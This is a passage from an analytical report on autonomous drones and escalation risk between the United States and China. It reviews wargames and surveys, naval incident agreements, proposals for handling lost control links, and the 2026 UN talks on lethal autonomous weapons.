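CNAS's exercise, which it reported in 2024, examined rules for uncrewed systems. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the scenario was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands and the United States sending forces to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the air and at sea. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the exercise, and participants included current and former American officials,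 senior officers, diplomats, academics and AI experts. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, also sent a participant.

The organisers split the participants into groups, told each group that a different set of rules for uncrewed systems had been in place before the crisis, and asked how events might unfold. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* explains that the players had to manage a standoff in which remote operators saw little, AI might behave unpredictably, and striking first had historically been an advantage at sea.

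Shugart concluded from the exercise that such rules might fail in a full-blown crisis, partly because both sides could find uncrewed systems useful. He calls these systems a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step that lets a government do more than protest without killing anyone. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, although it comes from a discussion of one scenario. The groups also differed in their rules, not in how autonomous their weapons were, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the rest of the crisis.

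### Whom would people blame?

If an autonomous weapon kills someone by mistake, escalation depends partly on whom the victims blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people on how people divide blame when a person and a machine, acting independently, both contribute to harm. In a crisis, however, the machine belongs to another country, and a victim might blame the software for the shot but still hold the government responsible for sending the weapon.

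Other surveys measure whether people approve of using such weapons at all. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. A fatal malfunction might therefore turn a country's own public against the weapon, making it easier for the government to apologise and withdraw it. But people's approval of their own country's weapons may not predict how angry they would be if a foreign one killed their compatriots.

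*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from 2026, criticises earlier experiments for relying almost entirely on Americans and often asking about attacks on "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Such attacks are very different from a naval confrontation between states in the Taiwan Strait.

Lin-Greenberg's book, *The Remote Revolution*, combines wargames, surveys and historical cases. According to a description on MIT's website, its findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. Lin-Greenberg is more careful, calling his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" in the book. He also told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is among the unanswered questions.

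### What the studies leave untested

The experiments have covered some of the arguments much better than others.

| Argument | Closest test among these studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines react faster than leaders can consult | RAND's wargame | Speed led to inadvertent escalation |
| The victim takes a malfunction for an order | Lamparth and colleagues, but only from the owner's side | The victim's beliefs remain untested |
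| Jamming looks like the start of an attack | None | Unknown |
| A commander about to lose the link strikes early or delegates | Wargame on cyber threats to nuclear command | Little rush to strike first, some pressure to delegate |
| Nobody can recall a weapon after a ceasefire | None | Unknown |
| Losing a machine allows a smaller response | Lin-Greenberg's wargames and survey | Strong support among American officers |
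| A malfunction offers a way out | None | Unknown |

Of these, the nuclear wargame comes closest to testing a threatened link. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran it with 580 players, some of whom learned that a cyberattack might disable their command network. Fear of losing the network encouraged some players to delegate authority in advance or automate the response, though it did not drive players straight to using nuclear weapons. The result is a warning for drone forces too, because a commander would presumably delegate the use of a drone more readily than the use of a nuclear weapon.

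Still, a threat to the network differs from losing contact during a crisis. A more direct test would give every team the same standoff and the same 20 armed drones. One group of teams would keep its link throughout, a second would lose it to obvious jamming, and a third would lose it without explanation. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of losing control, and comparing the second and third would show how much more dangerous the loss is when people think an enemy is responsible.

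The researchers could also vary what the drones do without a link. Commanders might wait if the drones would fly home, and act sooner if they expected the enemy to capture the drones. Other teams would need to play the rival, who sees the drones continue on their course and must decide whether anyone is still in charge of them.

### From players to presidents

Lin-Greenberg warns that wargames do not predict what will happen. Players know that nobody will die, and they decide in half an hour what a government might debate for days. Both could make them more willing to take risks than real leaders. If so, the restraint of the teams that lost drones is more convincing than the aggression of the teams that lost a crew, because players inclined to take risks still did not want to bomb Katunia over a drone.

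His players were also soldiers, while the final decision often belongs to a politician, who may care more about public opinion. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey study of nuclear threats, cites experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they knew the public supported it. Restraint would be easier if the public cared little about a lost drone and harder if a malfunction made people furious. But officers also shape the decision, because they draw up the options that politicians choose from.

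In a Taiwan wargame described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the team playing China attacked two Taiwanese island groups when an AI advised the American side, but backed down when people advised it. The institute thinks the Chinese team acted more boldly because the AI had signalled a preference for avoiding confrontation. If so, programming an AI for restraint could make an attack more likely. But the players on the Chinese team were Americans, and the institute acknowledges that they may have assumed Chinese leaders would think as they did.

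The players' experience with AI could also affect their choices. Horowitz argues that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may later trust it less than it deserves. Officials who had never used an automated weapon might therefore choose its control mode differently from officials who had seen one fail. A result from 2023 or 2024 may not hold for commanders who have since spent years working with autonomous drones.

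Real events only partly fit the wargames. Trump's decision to call off airstrikes in 2019 is close to what Lin-Greenberg would predict. The American strikes on Iran in May 2026 do not fit his prediction, although they followed the loss of an MQ-1, the same type of drone as in his wargame. But those strikes came during a war, a situation no team in the wargame faced.

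## Which agreements could lower the risk?

The crews of ships and aircraft can misread each other too. During the Cold War, American and Soviet captains had to guess at close range whether the other side meant to ram them, shoot at them or just annoy them, and the two governments eventually agreed on rules for such encounters. These rules are confidence-building measures, as are notices, hotlines and other steps meant to keep rivals from misreading each other. They can make the other side's behaviour easier to predict, though they do not usually reduce the number of weapons.

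### Rules for crewed ships and aircraft

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972, after talks that began in 1967. It requires captains to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, even when spying on the other side's ships. They may not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each navy gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger others. According to CNAS's 2021 paper, the agreement also set up regular consultations, which let officers discuss incidents away from the press.

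Collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe but did not stop, according to CNAS's 2024 report. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships had sailed within 12 miles of Crimea to assert a right of passage that the Soviet Union disputed. The agreement applies to the high seas, so it is debatable whether the Soviet captains broke it. Similar arguments are likely in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait, where China claims authority over waters that the United States considers international.

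In 2014, 21 navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in Qingdao, China. It sets out radio frequencies, signals and standard phrases for crews who may not share a language. It also lists actions a prudent commander avoids, such as pointing a fire-control radar at another ship. The code is voluntary. Later that year, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum with similar rules for encounters between their forces, and in 2015 they added a supplement on encounters in the air. Shugart notes that under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent.

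Dangerous approaches continued under the memorandum. A Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in 2018, and another crossed about 150 yards ahead of the USS Chung-Hoon in 2023. CNAS considers such approaches, which the memorandum should have prevented, violations of the international collision rules. China blamed the American ships for provoking the encounters. These cases show that the memorandum is not enough, but they don't prove it useless, because nobody knows how many more encounters there would have been without it.

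### Why drones fall outside the rules

The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, who must be under military discipline. The 1972 agreement uses a similar definition and covers only "manned" military aircraft. In 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone and flew in front of it. According to Shugart, the pilot would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. He finds that the 2014 memorandum and the code also appear to leave out uncrewed vessels, although the code mentions uncrewed aircraft.

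Adding the word "uncrewed" would not be enough, because the drafters wrote the rules to protect people. The memorandum discourages shining a laser at sailors, for example, but gives no guidance on blinding a drone boat's cameras or jamming its control link. The gap in coverage also weakens the salvage rule. When China took an American underwater glider in 2016, two years after signing the memorandum, it could have argued that the glider did not count as a military vessel.

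A captain worried about an approaching warship can call its bridge by radio, but a small drone boat may have no radio on the usual frequencies and nobody listening. Shugart finds the collision rules ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft, with little guidance on what two of them should do when they meet.

### Shugart's three steps

Shugart proposes that the United States start by declaring that it will apply the code and the two US–China agreements to uncrewed vessels and aircraft, ideally together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. This would not need China's consent. It would commit American forces to treat Chinese drones properly, but China could go on harassing American ones. The benefit would come mainly from setting an example. Shugart acknowledges that China might become more suspicious because the United States had moved first.

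As a next step, the two countries would negotiate a small amendment to the existing agreements through their regular talks on maritime safety. Each would accept that the agreements cover uncrewed systems and would promise to follow international guidance as far as practicable. This would fix the problem of definitions without requiring the countries to agree on what "autonomous" means.

Under the fuller agreement that Shugart proposes in CNAS's 2024 report, both sides would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with uncrewed ones, where feasible. Neither side would blind the sensors that uncrewed systems use to navigate and avoid collisions, or interfere with their control and communication systems. Each would notify the other if it lost effective control of an uncrewed system. They could also set aside areas where uncrewed systems could operate only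 if unarmed. Shugart doubts they would agree on permanent areas, but thinks either side could announce temporary ones when tensions rise.

Both sides would also promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines. Either side could suspend the other measures at any time, but not this one. However, CNAS lists nuclear payloads among the things a rival could not readily verify. One expert warned that such a promise might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons. The United States may want to keep people aboard nuclear-armed craft anyway. In 2016, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he planned for the new B-21 to have a crew. A wider ban would be harder to reach because Russia says it has tested Poseidon, an underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead.

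### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Their models were the 1972 agreement and prize law, which developed from the 12th century to regulate which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships had to identify themselves, and what happened to captured crews and cargo. Prize law is an especially good comparison for uncrewed systems that lose their communications link, because captains at sea could also be out of contact with their government, sometimes for months. But software needs more exact rules than captains did, because a captain could interpret a vague rule sensibly when something unexpected happened.

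Horowitz and Scharre want rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. An army that refuses to accept surrenders, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. A comparable rule for drone boats might be never to fire first. If a navy's boats broke it, other navies would probably start shooting at those boats on sight.

The agreement could also require states to share information about autonomous systems they send into disputed areas, and provide for consultations and perhaps a hotline. Officers could then ask privately how a drone would react if a ship came close, instead of testing it. States could declare some areas off-limits to autonomous systems, but Horowitz and Scharre expect this to be difficult in contested waters, because a government that keeps its forces out might seem to be giving up its claim.

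Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement.

Shugart's approach has a practical advantage over an agreement limited to autonomous systems. His rules would apply whether an officer was steering a boat or the boat was steering itself, so a captain could decide whether it had broken the rules without knowing how it was being controlled.

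### Which measures help when the link fails?

Most of the proposals concern uncrewed or autonomous systems in general. Their value can change considerably once an operator loses contact.

| Measure | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distances, no mock attacks | The operator can comply | Works only if the software complies |
| Radio frequencies for uncrewed systems | Another crew can question the operator | Nobody answers, except perhaps with a recorded message |
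| No interference with control links | Removes one cause of lost links | No help with faults, terrain or outside jamming |
| Notice of lost control | Not needed | Warns others that nobody can redirect the system |
| Areas closed to armed or autonomous systems | Fewer dangerous encounters | A system with faulty navigation may still enter |
| No firing first | Restrains operator and software | Works only if the software enforces it |
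| Advance notice of deployments | Others know what to expect | Makes it easier to identify a stray |
| Hotline | Officers can ask about strange behaviour | The owner can give the last known course and preset response |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems | Limits the worst outcome | Limits the worst outcome |

Only the ban on interference and the notice of lost control deal specifically with lost links. The notice is probably easier to adopt, since a navy may want others to know that a boat's strange behaviour is not deliberate. The navy's duty officer could report the boat's last position, speed and lost-link instructions over a hotline without broadcasting them to every ship nearby.

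None of these measures would stop a munition that is out of contact when a ceasefire begins, a danger Horowitz and Scharre warn about. A hotline would let states explain the attack, but to prevent it they would need to limit how long a disconnected weapon may remain active.

### Would navies give up jamming?

A promise not to interfere with control links would do the most of all these measures to keep people in charge. But it could also make shooting more likely, because jamming is one of the few ways to stop a drone without firing at it. Suppose a drone boat heads for an aircraft carrier at 30 knots and nobody answers the radio. A carrier captain who may not jam the boat has to let it come closer, put another ship in its way or destroy it.

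However, jamming might not stop the boat. If its software can continue an attack without a link, jamming only prevents the operator from calling the attack off. A captain who does not know what the boat is programmed to do when it loses its link cannot tell whether jamming will make the carrier safer.

Navies also have a selfish reason not to use their best jammers in peacetime, because each use gives a rival a chance to record the signals and adapt. In war they would want to use those jammers immediately, and no government is likely to give up a weapon that could disable a whole enemy fleet of remotely piloted boats. A ban on jamming is therefore plausible only in peacetime, and probably with an exception for self-defence. For example, the two navies could allow jamming only within five nautical miles. A boat at 30 knots would take ten minutes to cover that distance, which gives its owner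 time to respond to a call.

Even a limited ban on jamming would cause disputes, because links fail for many reasons. If each of 100 boats loses its link once every 50 days without jamming, the fleet averages two failures a day, and a suspicious owner could blame the rival for any of them. A nearby ship might record a jamming signal and work out its direction, but publishing the recording would reveal how good the ship's receivers are.

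The ban would also not cover jammers that neither navy controls. Russian jamming apparently diverted Ukrainian drones into Finland and Estonia, and an agreement between two Pacific navies would not prevent a similar incident.

### China's objections to verification

China has often resisted verification in arms control. According to CNAS's 2024 report, China tends to think inspections favour the stronger side, partly because some Chinese experts believe the United States misused inspections against the Soviet Union. China also tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments hope verification will build trust.

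This objection applies little to rules about visible behaviour, because each navy can check compliance with its own radar. It applies more to notices of lost control. If a boat hits a ship after its owner reported a lost link, the control records may be the only way to tell whether the report was true, and the owner would probably refuse to share them.

China also prefers multilateral verification to bilateral arrangements. Amending the 2014 code, which many navies share, might therefore be easier than negotiating a new agreement between China and the United States alone. China hosted the meeting where navies adopted the code, so it could present an updated version partly as its own achievement.

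### Calls that nobody answers

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. The United States and China also have ways to call each other, but China has not always accepted calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down an uncrewed Chinese balloon, the Pentagon requested a call between their defence ministers. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a dialogue.

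Shugart says that Chinese officials seem to regard military contacts as a reward for behaviour they consider less hostile, and that they try to discourage American operations near China by making them seem risky. If so, a better hotline would not solve the problem, because Beijing would see little benefit in making those operations safer.

China can also cancel the talks meant to improve the rules. It called off several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. They included the maritime safety talks, the obvious place to negotiate Shugart's amendments. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024. In November 2025, Hegseth announced that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels to deal with problems as they arise.

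A channel for reporting lost links could avoid some of the politics if duty officers could use it without going through ministers. They could send a short standard message whenever a system lost contact with its operators near the other side's forces. China might still ignore the message, but it would at least have been told about the lost link.

### Violations and suspension

States may break any of these rules when they see an advantage. India and China had several agreements to keep their disputed border calm, but their troops fought deadly clashes there in 2020. The agreements may still have saved lives because, according to CNAS, they led troops to fight with fists and clubs instead of firearms.

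Under prize law, a submarine was supposed to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire and ramming. Navies abandoned the rule in the First World War because obeying it would have taken away the submarine's main advantage. By the same logic, a rule that drone boats must keep their distance from crewed ships is more likely to last than a rule that they must never fight without a link to a human operator. Keeping their distance would limit a navy very little, while requiring a link could make its fleet useless under jamming.

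A rule may also do harm when someone breaks it. A government that discovers a violation might feel entitled to retaliate for conduct it would otherwise have tolerated. CNAS warns that in a crisis this could make escalation more likely than if there had been no agreement.

Shugart's suspension clause is a concession to this problem, since neither government would be likely to sign an agreement it could not suspend. But a sudden suspension could look like preparation for an attack. Requiring two or three days' notice would reduce that danger, though a government that expected to need its jammers immediately would probably reject the requirement. The measures are therefore much better suited to ordinary encounters that might start a crisis than to a crisis that has already begun.

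### What the UN draft covers

The United Nations talks in Geneva cover which autonomous weapons states may use and how, not what rival forces do when they meet. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The word "instrument" was deliberately neutral and could mean a treaty or a political declaration.

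The experts' report, adopted on 4 September 2026, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this definition could be very broad because it depends on capability. A sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could supply a target to one. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only a "functionally integrated combination" of parts.

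The delegates disagreed more about human control. Earlier drafts called for "human judgment and control", and the chair proposed changing this to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), because the older phrase could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate the weapon.

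One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may be only seconds away. The requirement would also have stopped a munition from choosing targets after it lost contact if people had to be able to intervene, though the munition might have been allowed to continue if setting limits beforehand was enough.

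The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position between constant supervision and a purely general standard. It told the delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. It wanted mandatory measures, including limiting targets to those that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a house that soldiers are using would not, because the soldiers may have left by the time the weapon arrives. It also wanted to restore a reference to the number of engagements. Canada replied that states should be able to choose measures to suit the circumstances. Such mandatory limits could still restrain a weapon that had lost its communications link.

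The United States and Russia weakened the text on the last day by securing the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan's report for China's state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the deletions included requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably. The two countries each brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed meeting, where smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

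### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The talks ran past their Friday deadline into the night.

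Supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

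On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the parties did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. They also did not settle what it will prohibit or how much human control it will require.

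According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so it got a faster timetable than it wanted but avoided a commitment to a treaty. Russia kept its veto over every later step. China's role is less clear. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text and does not mention China. China has supported a ban in principle but defined the weapons it would prohibit very narrowly.

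Løvold favours a treaty and concludes that states will now have to pursue one outside the convention. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put some pressure on them through public opinion and their allies, but it would not bind the navies most likely to meet in the Taiwan Strait.

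According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the convention has 128 parties and has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. Given that record, two years may be optimistic. Even a strong text would mainly restrict what states build and how they use it in armed conflict. A captain facing a silent drone boat in peacetime would still need rules on distance, jamming and notices of lost control.

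### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could agree on such rules without waiting for the other 126 parties. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed that November, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions that use AI came two years later.

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is too general to guide a naval officer. But a statement by both presidents would give military negotiators some authority to work out the details, provided China describes the agreement the same way.

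The two navies could start with armed drone boats that patrol near each other's ships in peacetime. They could agree that a boat that loses its link will hold fire and either stop or leave by a published route, and that its owner will report the lost link. Officers could use the regular maritime safety talks to raise cases in which a boat did something else.
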